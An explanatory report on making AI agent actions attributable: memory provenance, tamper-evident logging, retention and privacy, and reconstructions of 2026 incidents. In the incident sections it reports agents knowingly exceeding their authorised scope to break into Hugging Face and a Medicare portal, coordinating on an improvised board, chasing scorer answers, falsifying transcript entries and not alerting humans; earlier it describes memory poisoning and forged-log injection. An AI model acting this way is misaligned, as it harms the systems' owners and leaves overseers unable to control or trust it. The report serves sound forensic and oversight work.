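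How OpenClaw would have classed a note based on the supplier's email depends on the version. In July 2026, according to OpenClaw's *Memory architecture*, text the agent derived from a tool's output took on the class of whoever had started the turn. If Alice was the registered owner, the note would therefore have counted as trusted. By October, a tool could mark its result as coming from the network, and OpenClaw would then treat everything the agent wrote later in that turn as untrusted. If the email tool didn't mark its result this way, OpenClaw would still have accepted the supplier's rule as the agent's own note.

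OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion* describes further gaps. Handwritten notes and direct edits by the agent may have no recorded source, and OpenClaw doesn't fully track changes made through shell commands. MEMORY.md has one trust record for the whole file, and it identifies only the latest tracked write. If the agent had added the refund rule on 1 June and something harmless on 11 June, the record would point to the session of 11 June, and an investigator who relied on it would read the wrong transcript. According to an OpenClaw design plan, missing provenance never blocks recall, so the agent can still use an entry that has no recorded source.

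OpenClaw advises that notes about approvals include who has the authority, when the note applies and when it expires. If the agent had followed this advice on 1 June, it would have had to write "source: supplier" next to a rule about the wholesaler's refunds, and a person reviewing the file could have caught the mistake. OpenClaw also warns in the same guidance that memory "does not enforce policy".

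### State outside the monitored store

An investigator can have a complete history of the memory files and still miss state that influenced an agent's actions. In the study by Wilson and colleagues, Ghost and another agent ran "without memory", meaning that their memory files were empty at the start of each session and their rules forbade them to use earlier logs. But Moltbook still had their old posts. The first step of HEARTBEAT.md was to check notifications and answer comments on those posts, so the agents encountered their earlier activity through the website. OpenClaw also kept a persistent session for each agent between scheduled runs, which emptying the memory files would not by itself clear.

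The same could happen at the wholesaler. If the agent had written "no approval needed" in a comment field of the sales system on 1 June and saved nothing in memory, a tool would have returned that comment with the customer's details on 12 June. Both the model and a later reader might then have taken it for a colleague's remark. The harness can prevent this confusion by adding the run identifier to everything the agent writes in an outside service.

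The working directory leaves similar gaps in the record. An agent may save a spreadsheet of past refunds, or a script containing an account number, and use the file weeks later. OpenClaw also stores its settings, credentials and transcripts outside the workspace folder, so a version history of that folder doesn't include them.

### Drift in long-running agents

Behaviour can also change gradually, through many small edits, none of them obviously wrong. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of drift: stored facts become less accurate, often because of repeated summarising; the agent settles into poor ways of doing a task; or biases accumulate in memory and pull the agent away from its original instructions. For the first kind, the paper converts the current memory and a trusted reference copy into numerical representations of their meaning and measures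 the distance between them. This could flag a general change of subject, but it would probably be worse at catching a change from "$500" to "$5,000", because almost everything else in the note would be the same. Comparing the two texts directly is a better test for rules and amounts.

A true and harmless note can also affect an action it has nothing to do with. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories of a user's traits, such as impatience or concern about cost, for tasks where those traits were irrelevant. Across 105 scenarios, the memories degraded the parameters of the agents' tool calls at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for neutral memories. The researchers had refined the scenarios to provoke the effect, so it is presumably rarer in normal use. The harness should therefore log every memory it loads,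 including those that look irrelevant.

There is less evidence about drift over months. *Agent Drift* (2026) projects that drift could affect nearly half of long-running agents, cut task success by 42% and more than triple the need for human intervention. These figures come from a simulation and depend on its assumptions, so they don't show how often deployed agents drift.

### Making state attributable

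Keeping more memory doesn't solve the problem. *Springdrift* (2026) describes a harness designed to let operators reconstruct past decisions, and warns that adding memory to an ordinary agent gives "recall without accountability". The harness's own memory is append-only, meaning new entries never overwrite old ones. An operator with a more conventional harness can get much of the same benefit in five steps.

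1. **Version every file that can reach the context.** The harness should save a version at each write, with the run and the author, because a nightly backup misses a file that changed twice in a day. OpenClaw automatically sets up the version-control program Git for new workspaces if it is installed, but somebody still has to save the versions. The first save command in its guide leaves out MEMORY.md, though the later one includes it. Memoir, a small add-on, saves a version at every memory write.
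2. **Store the author and the source of each memory entry separately.** The agent was the author of the refund note, and the supplier was its source.
3. **Record what the harness put into each context.** A list of the items, with a version and a hash for each, is enough if the operator keeps the items themselves. It must also show any cuts. When MEMORY.md grows too long, OpenClaw leaves the file intact but gives the model a shortened copy, so the file alone can be misleading.
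4. **Keep every summary together with the text it replaced.** The entry should identify the model and the prompt that produced the summary.
5. **Log deletions.** The log needs the entry's identifier, the time, the person or program that deleted it and the reason. OpenClaw's command for forgetting a session also removes saved earlier versions of its long-term memory, though it leaves the original transcript.

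With these steps in place, the wholesaler's record of the note might look like this, again with invented values:

```
Entry       M-0147
Text        refunds under $500 need no approval
Written     1 June 10:42 UTC, run 0601-C, step 14
Author      returns agent 4.2, in a session with Alice
Source      supplier's email, returned by the email tool at step 12
Authority   none recorded
Expiry      none
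Loaded by   every daily run from 2 June to 12 June
```

The model proposed the refund at step 8 of run 0612-A, and the list of items in its context for that step includes entry M-0147. The entry's hash matches the 1 June version, so nobody had changed the note since then. The entry traces back to step 14 of run 0601-C. The context for that step contains Alice's order and the supplier's email, but no message from Alice about approvals and no company rule that matches the note.

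The investigator can then read the email. Suppose it said, "On our side, refunds under $500 need no approval." The supplier would have been describing its own practice, and the agent would have left out "on our side" when it saved the note. The supplier would then be a source of the rule even though it never tried to influence the wholesaler. Nobody could have learned this from the note alone.

The wholesaler would have to look quickly. According to OpenClaw's *Store maintenance and retention*, the harness by default removes the separate session of a scheduled run after 24 hours and the history of such runs after seven days. Ordinary sessions stay for 30 days. If the customer complained on 14 June, the wholesaler might still have the conversation in which the agent saved the note, but it would not have the record of the run that paid the money unless an archived copy survived.

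This trail shows that the model had the note when it proposed the refund, and it shows where the note came from. To find out whether the note changed what the model did, the investigator would have to replay step 8 without it. But the wholesaler can act at once on the last line of the record, which shows that ten earlier runs had loaded the same note. Any refund under $500 since 2 June may therefore have gone out without approval.

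## Keeping the records trustworthy: tamper evidence, custody, retention and privacy

The history of the refund note is good evidence only if nobody changed it before the investigator opened it. The wholesaler owns the machines and could have changed it to make its agent look careful. An intruder could have changed it to hide a break-in. The agent may also have write access to its own log. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents log to a simple file, which a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite. A changed log can also steer the agent. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) added a forged entry to the transcripts of three widely used coding agents in *Ring-0 by Default*, and all three agents loaded it as a user's message when they resumed the session.

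*Auditable Agents* (2026) grades protection on four levels: none, append-only storage, entries linked by hashes, and digital signatures. Only two of the approaches it surveyed had any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

### Hash chains

A hash chain links each log entry to everything before it. The harness uses a hash function $H$, such as SHA-256, to compute a hash for each entry from the previous hash and the new record:

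$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, \text{record}_i)$$

Here $\|$ means that the harness joins the two pieces of data, and $h_0$ is an agreed starting value. Suppose the log of the refund has three entries, and somebody later changes the account number in entry 2 to make it look as if the harness had requested the right account. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Original record | Original hash | Record after the change | Recomputed hash |
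|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Timer starts run 0612-A | a31f | Same | a31f |
| 2 | Refund $480 to account ending 4471 | 7c09 | Refund $480 to account ending 8820 | 58b6 |
| 3 | Refund service returns "accepted" | e4d2 | Same | 0f7a |

If the editor changes only the record, the stored hash 7c09 no longer matches it. Replacing 7c09 with 58b6 moves the mismatch to entry 3. But if the editor replaces that hash too, the chain is valid again. Rebuilding even a long chain takes little time, and only someone who had saved e4d2 before the edit could tell that anything had changed.

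Signing the entries helps only if the editor doesn't have the signing key. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that takes little computation and protects entries written before an intruder took over the machine. The machine derives a new key after each entry and destroys the old one, so an intruder who arrives at 04:00 can't recreate the key from 03:12. A separate trusted machine holds the starting key and can check the log. However, a wholesaler that controls both machines could still regenerate every key.

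### Merkle trees

To check one entry against the latest hash of a chain, an outsider has to process everything that came after it. A Merkle tree makes this much faster. The log software hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and continues until one hash remains, called the root. For four entries with hashes $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$:

$$\text{root} = H\big(H(a \,\|\, b) \,\|\, H(c \,\|\, d)\big)$$

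Suppose $c$ is the hash of the refund record and the customer already has the root. To prove that the refund is in the log, the wholesaler hands over the record, $d$ and $H(a \,\|\, b)$. The customer hashes the record to get $c$, combines it with the other two hashes and compares the result with the root. The customer learns nothing about the other refunds except some hashes.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to this inclusion proof. A log of 1,048,576 entries ($2^{20}$) needs 20 hashes, which is 640 bytes with SHA-256. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), reported that for a log of 80 million events, a hash chain might need 800 megabytes of data to prove that one event was present, while their tree-based prototype needed 3 kilobytes.

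They also assumed that the log's owner might be dishonest from the start. Their trees can prove that a newer root still includes everything under an older one, so an auditor who kept last week's root can detect a rebuilt log. But a dishonest owner could show different versions to different auditors, so the auditors have to compare their roots or get them from one public place. Whatever its data structure, a log is tamper-evident only if someone checks it.

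Certificate Transparency, which dates from 2013, applies this idea to the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The certificates go into public Merkle-tree logs, which anyone can scan for certificates issued by mistake or through fraud.

### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines these methods for AI agents. The recorder intercepts each tool call and stores the proposed action, the checks it went through, any human approval, the command that actually ran, its effects, the sources in the context, the code versions and the chain of delegation. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because providers may forbid customers from logging it.

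The recorder puts a hash of this content into a small record and adds the record to a hash chain. Every 100 events, it builds a Merkle tree with root $M_t$ and links it to the previous batch:

$$R_t = H(M_t \,\|\, R_{t-1})$$

It then publishes the 32-byte $R_t$ on a public blockchain, a ledger that no single company controls. The full content stays encrypted in the operator's storage.

The design assumes that an attacker takes over the agent's machine and then edits, deletes or reorders old entries, or shows different histories to different people. It does not guarantee that entries written after the takeover are true. Bindschaedler and colleagues tried each attack at ten positions in a log of 10,000 synthetic events. The hash chain alone caught every reordering, nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed only the edit and deletion of the final entry, which has no later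 entry to expose the change. The Merkle trees caught those as well. Only the published roots exposed a second, internally consistent version of the log. These results follow almost directly from the mathematics, so the test mainly confirms that the software implements it correctly.

Recording an event added little overhead, taking a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. About one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because the recorder had to prepare and sign a publication. At the prices the study assumed, publishing roots for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain and $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

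An attacker can rewrite whatever the recorder has not yet published. At one event per second, publishing in batches of 100 gives an attacker up to 100 seconds to alter an event. But if the wholesaler's agent produced only 40 events a night, the first batch would not close until the third night, so the recorder should publish on a schedule when an agent produces few events.

The blockchain is often unnecessary. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that storage nobody can overwrite is enough for an internal audit, and that a timestamping service may be cheaper when both sides already trust it. They recommend a public blockchain for disputes between organisations that never agreed on a neutral party. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) also allows other anchors, but warns that an append-only log inside the operator's own systems still requires trust in the operator. The wholesaler could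 get most of the benefit by emailing the latest hash to its outside accountant every night.

### What an intact log leaves open

An intact hash chain doesn't show that the harness recorded every event, or that what it recorded was true. Bindschaedler and colleagues say their recorder does not attempt completeness. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a coding harness that kept a hash chain over its own log and was made to write false records. The chain verified in all 28 runs, including 14 in which the harness left out a reply from the model and 14 in which it added a sentence the model had never produced.

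Real harnesses also lose information without any intent to deceive. When a model sent several tool calls at once to SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, the harness rejected them and prompted the model for a single call. It did not save the model's reply or the rejection. Such gaps, some caused by calls with invalid arguments, affected 19 of 28 runs with one model. An investigator reading the log could conclude that the model had proposed one action when it had proposed three.

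Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal whether someone has altered a record. Dai and colleagues changed one place in each of 115 records and asked readers whether anyone had altered them. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

### Independent records

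The usual remedy is to compare the harness's log with a record that someone else kept. Dai and colleagues placed one recorder between the harness and the model, and another around the computer the agent worked on. Software then compared the recorders' ledger with the harness's log, treating items missing from the log as omissions and items found only there as invented or changed.

With rules fixed in advance, this method caught 64 of 66 alterations in runs with a new model and reported no fabrications in 84 unaltered logs. It did worse on an earlier set of logs, wrongly flagging 37 of 115 originals even after allowing for the exceptions named beforehand. The method also needs both recorders. When the harness told the model that a failed test had passed, the false result also entered the ledger of model traffic, and only the record of how the test program exited showed that the test had failed.

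For refunds, the obvious second record is the bank's. If the bank statement for 12 June lists 41 refunds and the agent's log lists 40, the log is missing one, but the agent may not have sent it. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a constructed example in which a log with a valid signature lists three emails, but the mail gateway recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao would leave the question undecided until another record identifies the sender.

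Disproving a claim about an agent is much easier than proving one. Suppose the wholesaler claims that a person approved every refund in June. Finding one refund by the agent that has no approval in a complete record of approvals disproves this. To prove the claim, the wholesaler needs an independent record that would have shown any unapproved refund. Zhao proves, under a simple model of who writes which records, that no amount of signing and hashing the operator's own entries can replace that independent record.

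| Remedy | Changes it can expose | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A separate recorder, with storage the agent can't write to | Edits by the agent, and omissions or inventions by the harness | Actions that bypass the recorder, and changes by an operator who controls both |
| A log kept by another party, such as the bank | Missing or invented payments, even if the operator is dishonest | The instructions, notes and emails behind a payment |
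| Regular publication of the latest hash | Later edits, deletions and rebuilt chains | Events nobody logged, false entries, and changes made before publication |

The wholesaler should probably start with the separate recorder and nightly publication, since both are cheap. If it published a hash every midnight, someone would still have nearly 21 hours to rewrite the entry from 03:12. The bank's statement covers that gap for the payment, though not for the note. Dai and colleagues kept their recorder separate by giving its database its own access rights and blocking every network route out of the agent's environment except the one through the recorder.

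### How long model providers keep a copy

The model provider's records can also serve as an independent check on the log, because the provider receives the context and produces the reply. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched their ledger byte for byte. To do the same, the wholesaler would have to log the provider's identifier for each call and request the stored copy before the provider deletes it.

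| Service | Normal retention | Under zero-retention terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Responses API | Responses for at least 30 days unless the customer turns storage off; abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days | No stored responses, and no customer content in the monitoring logs |
| OpenAI's hosted agents | Until the customer deletes the data | Not eligible |
| Anthropic's API, most models | Deletion within 30 days | Nothing stored once the response has gone out |
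| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including later 5.x versions | 30 days | Available only with Anthropic's express authorisation |
| Anthropic's Managed Agents | Until the customer deletes the transcripts | Not eligible |

These periods come from OpenAI's guide to API data and two Anthropic pages that don't quite agree. *How long do you store my organization's data?* says the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days. *API and data retention* says that, for most models, it keeps no conversation content by default. An operator should therefore not count on Anthropic having a copy. One exception is that Anthropic may keep content for up to two years if its safety systems flag it, even under zero-retention terms.

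A 30-day retention limit is short for an agent with long-term memory. If the customer complained on 5 July, the provider might still have the model call of 12 June, which would confirm that the note was in the context. But it would already have deleted the call of 1 June, in which the model turned the supplier's email into a rule.

Under zero-retention terms, the provider would normally keep no record of either call after answering it. The inquiry would then depend on the wholesaler's own logs, with nothing from the provider to check them against. Zero retention can still be a reasonable choice for a company with confidential data, but the company should keep full transcripts itself and publish their hashes. Customers without zero-retention terms may also have to make their own copies. OpenAI keeps the logs on its compliance platform for only 30 days, so customers who want them for longer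 must download them continuously.

Providers have their own reasons to want records. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that some risks appear only across several interactions, such as when an agent continues after someone tells it to stop. OpenAI's solution is to leave the content on the customer's systems, or store it under keys that only the customer holds, while automated software looks for signs of misuse. Anthropic has a similar scheme in which customers can keep activity logs in their own cloud storage, under their own keys and access rules, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reports that these logs include prompts and responses.

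Such schemes make a transcript more likely to survive, but they also weaken it as evidence against the customer. If the wholesaler controls the storage and the keys, it can delete the 12 June transcript or refuse to decrypt it. The provider's copy is independent only while the provider holds that copy, or at least a hash of it.

A zero-retention promise also doesn't guarantee that no copy exists. The security company Dragos sent about two million prompts containing fake login details to AI services and watched for attempts to use them. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports signs of leaks at at least three companies that run models. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many such companies, removed three of them and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, each an entry point to one company's version of a model. A customer of such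 a service may not know who has its prompts, so thieves could obtain them while the customer's own investigator doesn't know where to ask for a copy.

### Personal data in the log

Surapani and colleagues point out that a complete agent log is a valuable target for attackers because it can contain the whole task, the model's reasoning, personal data and details of access tokens. The context for the $480 refund might include the name, address and account number of everyone who returned something that day, even if only one of those refunds is in dispute.

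Removing personal details before storage, known as redaction, protects customers best but can destroy evidence. Without the account number, nobody could find out where the $480 went. The harness can instead replace each account number with its own code, used throughout the log, and store the key to the codes separately with stricter access. Investigators could then follow one account through the log without seeing its number.

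If the log holds only hashes and the originals are stored elsewhere, the operator can delete an original without breaking the chain. But someone can still recover a short value from its plain hash by guessing. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possibilities, and an ordinary computer can hash them all within minutes to find the match. The harness should therefore add a long random value to the data before hashing it, and delete that value along with the original.

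Encryption works in a similar way. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that clears the encrypted content after the retention period, keeps the row and adds the deletion to the chain as a new entry. The chain still verifies because its hashes never covered the encrypted text. Agent Flight Recorder gives every event its own key, so the wholesaler could let an auditor read three events out of a thousand. But each batch has one key that generates all its event keys, so an auditor who obtained the batch key, for example through a court order, could read the whole batch.

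That design also complicates deletion. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that destroying an event's key has no effect if the batch key can still regenerate it. In their scheme, a single master secret generates the batch keys, so an operator who kept that secret could recover those too. The researchers leave open whether deleting data by destroying its keys satisfies data protection law.

An operator might also use privacy as an excuse to remove embarrassing entries. Crosby and Wallach designed their trees so that the log's owner can delete old events under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else. For instance, the wholesaler could show that it had removed only routine refunds more than a year old.

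The retention period for a saved note and its source should start on the day the agent stops using the note. Otherwise the supplier's email could be deleted while the agent was still approving refunds under the rule taken from it. Keeping one email and one transcript for as long as the note is in use, and then for as long as customers can complain or the law requires, would expose far less personal data than keeping every run for years.

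## Reconstructing an incident: the Hugging Face and Medicare cases of 2026

The wholesaler can investigate its refund mostly with its own records. In two real incidents in the summer of 2026, the evidence was split between the company that ran the agents and the organisation whose systems the agents entered.

### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that it had stopped an intrusion into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the intrusion as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company had a log of more than 17,000 events. Using AI models, its staff took hours instead of days to work out the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys.

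The company did not know which model had powered the agent or who had run it. It wrongly suggested that the model was either a commercial one whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an unrestricted one that anyone could download. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills internally and had switched off some of the usual safeguards for the test.

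Hugging Face published a much more detailed timeline on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its summary, which covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Hugging Face could not have reconstructed all of these from its own logs. The agents had worked from a computer outside both companies, and Hugging Face recovered some of their logs from it while stopping the intrusion. Staff then matched the commands in those logs with Hugging Face's own server records. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily totals, including 7,677 actions (about 44%) on 11 July.

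These records were good evidence of what the agents did and in what order. They showed which systems the agents had reached and that the agents had opened no customer content except five datasets. This information was enough for Hugging Face to repair the damage and work out whom to warn.

The records contained much weaker evidence of why it happened. Hugging Face believed that the agent wanted to steal the answers to its test, but called this an inference. Fortune (2026) went further, reporting that the AI hadn't known it was hacking. A list of commands couldn't establish this, because a model that thinks it has permission can send the same command as one that knows it doesn't. Hugging Face also referred to "the agent", although several hundred agents had taken part.

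### How the two companies connected their cases

According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, but nobody at first connected it to the intrusion.

On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files they had preserved from an outside storage account that the agents had used. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. Willison, who made a timeline from OpenAI's later conference talk, highlights this detail. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers.

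The credentials alone would have been weak evidence, since they were already exposed on the internet, where anyone could have copied them. But both investigations found the same credentials, storage account and server name, which made a coincidence very unlikely. This match identified the company, but OpenAI still had to find out from its own records which models had acted and what they had been told to do.

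### The outside inquiry at OpenAI

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine those records. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published their findings on 26 August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They analysed about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' reasoning, and had a copy of an improvised message board on which agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files.

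About 1,200 agents had used the board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

The researchers took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked to add, and OpenAI set the dates in scope. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

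The finding on the agents' instructions is the most useful for attribution. OpenAI gave the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a specified weakness in a specified program. The instructions limited each agent to that weakness and did not call for an attack on Hugging Face. In one transcript, the model reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Many agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and joined it anyway, which contradicts Fortune's claim that the AI hadn't known it was hacking.

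Agents on the board also received requests and assignments from each other, which they may have treated as instructions. One coordinating agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents the researchers picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. In another case, an agent asked the board for consent to email the owner of a dataset. A second agent refused on ethical grounds, and the first obeyed.

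An investigator tracing one of these assignments back could go through several agents without reaching a person who had authorised the attack. None of the agents had authority over Hugging Face's systems to delegate. Some agents began signing their messages cryptographically on 13 July, after one accidentally posted as another. The signatures could help show which agent sent an order, but not that it had the right to give it.

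Requests from other agents explain only part of the attack. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help other agents. It also found that 97 wanted to learn about the scorer, the software that would grade their work, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. Agents could have several motives, but for about 60% the main one was to understand the scorer, and for about 30% it was to find solutions or other agents' records. Hugging Face's theory about stolen answers was reasonable but probably missed the most common motive.

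These figures need some caution because Wijk and colleagues had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, as many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The agents were based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and they made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

The AI analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. When an agent gave a malicious code change a harmless-sounding description, the AI's summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive. A second AI reviewer suggested that the first had, if anything, made the behaviour sound too worrying. The researchers checked what they could but had to trust much of the analysis. The message count is probably the most reliable figure, because it comes from text-matching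 rules and attempts to decode the files. The figure of 700 attackers and the breakdown of motives depend on an AI's reading of the transcripts.

### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, agrees with the outside inquiry about the models and most of the sequence of events. It also covers earlier warnings, which were largely outside the inquiry's remit. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which OpenAI's staff traced to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. After an outage and some security fixes, tests of this kind resumed on 7 July.

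Neither report shows that anyone at OpenAI ordered the attack. But people set the tasks, switched off safeguards, let one run continue and restarted the tests. Investigators could establish this only from OpenAI's records. The outside researchers also looked for agents that had tried to alert a human. They found none, though between three and six had considered it.

OpenAI also looked at why so many agents had strayed from their tasks. The test's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and some of these were probably impossible. Yet these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Training also seems to have contributed. OpenAI found cases in which a model had received a reward after getting around the limits of its environment, and this kind of behaviour became more common during one of the research model's training runs.

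OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to break into other systems could drop more than a hundredfold when it ran with the harness and system prompt that customers get. Although the experiments were preliminary, a drop this large makes it hard to blame the model's disposition alone.

The two accounts differ on motive. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions and emphasizes the scorer less. They also differ on how reliable the records are. Wijk and colleagues estimate that over 7% of their transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, though the cases they found were small and obvious tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. These statements could both be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts the researchers received, but neither report explains whether they are.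 The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they couldn't address the difference.

### The Medicare portal

Hugging Face knew about the intrusion into its systems before it knew who was responsible. Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, apparently learned of an intrusion only when OpenAI wrote to it.

An internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending entered a Medicare statistics portal on 18 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body, then turned to the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found the activity by mid-August while reviewing old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face incident. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal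 in June* (2026) reports that the agent reached four government systems in all.

OpenAI notified Services Australia on 10 September by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff read the email the next day and confirmed on 15 September that the portal had a vulnerability. That made OpenAI's account plausible but did not show what the agent had done in June. To check that, the agency would need the portal's own logs from that night, if it still had them.

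Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident a "hack" on 24 September. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) objected that the portal was public and that anyone could download statistics from it without logging in. Albanese also said that the agent had written files to an internal server, while OpenAI's public account mentioned only aggregate statistics and internal file names. Neither side had released the agent's logs, so the public could not check either account against them.

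The government has since released OpenAI's email, and on 23 November a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. In its email, OpenAI wrote that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions "without a private account or password", had read parts of internal program files and settings, and had created a small test file. So OpenAI had confirmed the disputed file-writing to the agency two weeks before Albanese spoke. "Hack" seems a fair word for what the model did, even though the portal was open to the public.

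The tabled documents are correspondence, though, and don't include the agent's transcript. OpenAI offered to give Services Australia supporting evidence, so the agency may have seen more than the public has. Without the transcript, outsiders can't check the exact wording of the task or whether the model realised that it had gone beyond the public service. Both questions could be answered in the Hugging Face inquiry because OpenAI had shared the transcripts with people outside the company.

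### The order of work

The two cases suggest that investigators should first preserve the records, then align their timestamps, merge the records from both sides, and finally state what is missing.

Evidence should be preserved before systems are repaired, because repairs can destroy it. On 6 July, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI replaced the server on which agents had been leaving each other messages. According to Wijk and colleagues, this erased the earlier message board. OpenAI says it had preserved the old server's storage, and its timeline includes messages from May and June, so some of the messages apparently survive. But the outside researchers saw only one transcript from before the replacement, and they had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that they were not missing any critical steps.

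OpenAI copied the later board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it. The researchers think it unlikely that agents changed the messages, but they can't rule it out. With an earlier copy, protected by a published hash, they could have checked whether any messages posted before that copy was made had been changed.

Investigators may also need the model itself. OpenAI locked away the research model after the incident, which was sensible for safety, but the outside researchers then could not run it to test their explanations. Preservation would be much easier at the wholesaler, where somebody should copy the agent's note, settings and transcripts before anyone corrects the note or updates the model.

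The next step is to put every record on the same clock. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues looked for moments when an agent had learned the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times in between. If an agent saw time $t_a$ at step $a$ and time $t_b$ at step $b$, the estimate for a step $k$ between them is

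$$t_k = t_a + \frac{k-a}{b-a}\,(t_b - t_a)$$

An agent that saw 14:00 at step 200 and 14:30 at step 260 would thus have reached step 220 at about 14:10. The researchers tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from their neighbours. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, and 99.8% were within five minutes. But the worst was about nine hours off, and known times tend to cluster, so the method is probably less accurate in long stretches without any known times.

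Time zones can also cause mistakes. The Medicare access took place on 18 June in UTC but between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia. OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 am on 10 September in Australia, which was still 9 September in UTC. News reports counted 84 days between the two events because they used the UTC date for the first and the Australian date for the second, but the difference is 83 days in either time zone. One day hardly matters here, but the same mistake in a log could make an approval given after an action appear to come before it, or the reverse.

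With the clocks aligned, investigators can merge the records. The two reports of 26 August agree closely on most of the main events.

| Event | Wijk and colleagues (UTC) | OpenAI (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents start a message board after the server's replacement | 8 July, by 17:00 for a small board and 23:00 for the main one | 8 July, 16:01 |
| An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials | 10 July, about 09:40 | 10 July, 09:41 |
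| A Hugging Face server first discloses internal data | 11 July, about 04:40 | 11 July, 04:38 |
| An agent first runs a command on a Hugging Face server | 11 July, about 16:00 | 11 July, 16:07 |

The times in the first row probably differ because the two reports define the event differently. The agent that started the main board discovered how to create entries there about seven hours before it posted its first message, and made some test entries in between. OpenAI's 16:01 entry could be one of those tests or could belong to the smaller board. An investigator who assumed both reports described the same event might wrongly conclude that one clock was seven hours off.

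Both reports rely on data from OpenAI, so their agreement provides less support than agreement between independent sources would. Hugging Face's records are a better check. They show the most activity on 11 July, the same day messages on the board peaked.

Merging records also helps identify which agent did what. Agents on the board chose their own names, and anyone could post under any name. At first, the researchers weren't sure that a name always belonged to the same agent. Once they had most of the transcripts, they could trace almost any message to the run that produced it, and found that the names were usually consistent.

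The last step is to measure what is missing. By the researchers' second visit, OpenAI had given them about 285 transcripts, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers drew a random sample of 100 messages from the board and looked for their authors in these transcripts. They could trace only three of the 15 messages about Hugging Face. OpenAI later traced six, but by either count, most of the relevant activity was missing.

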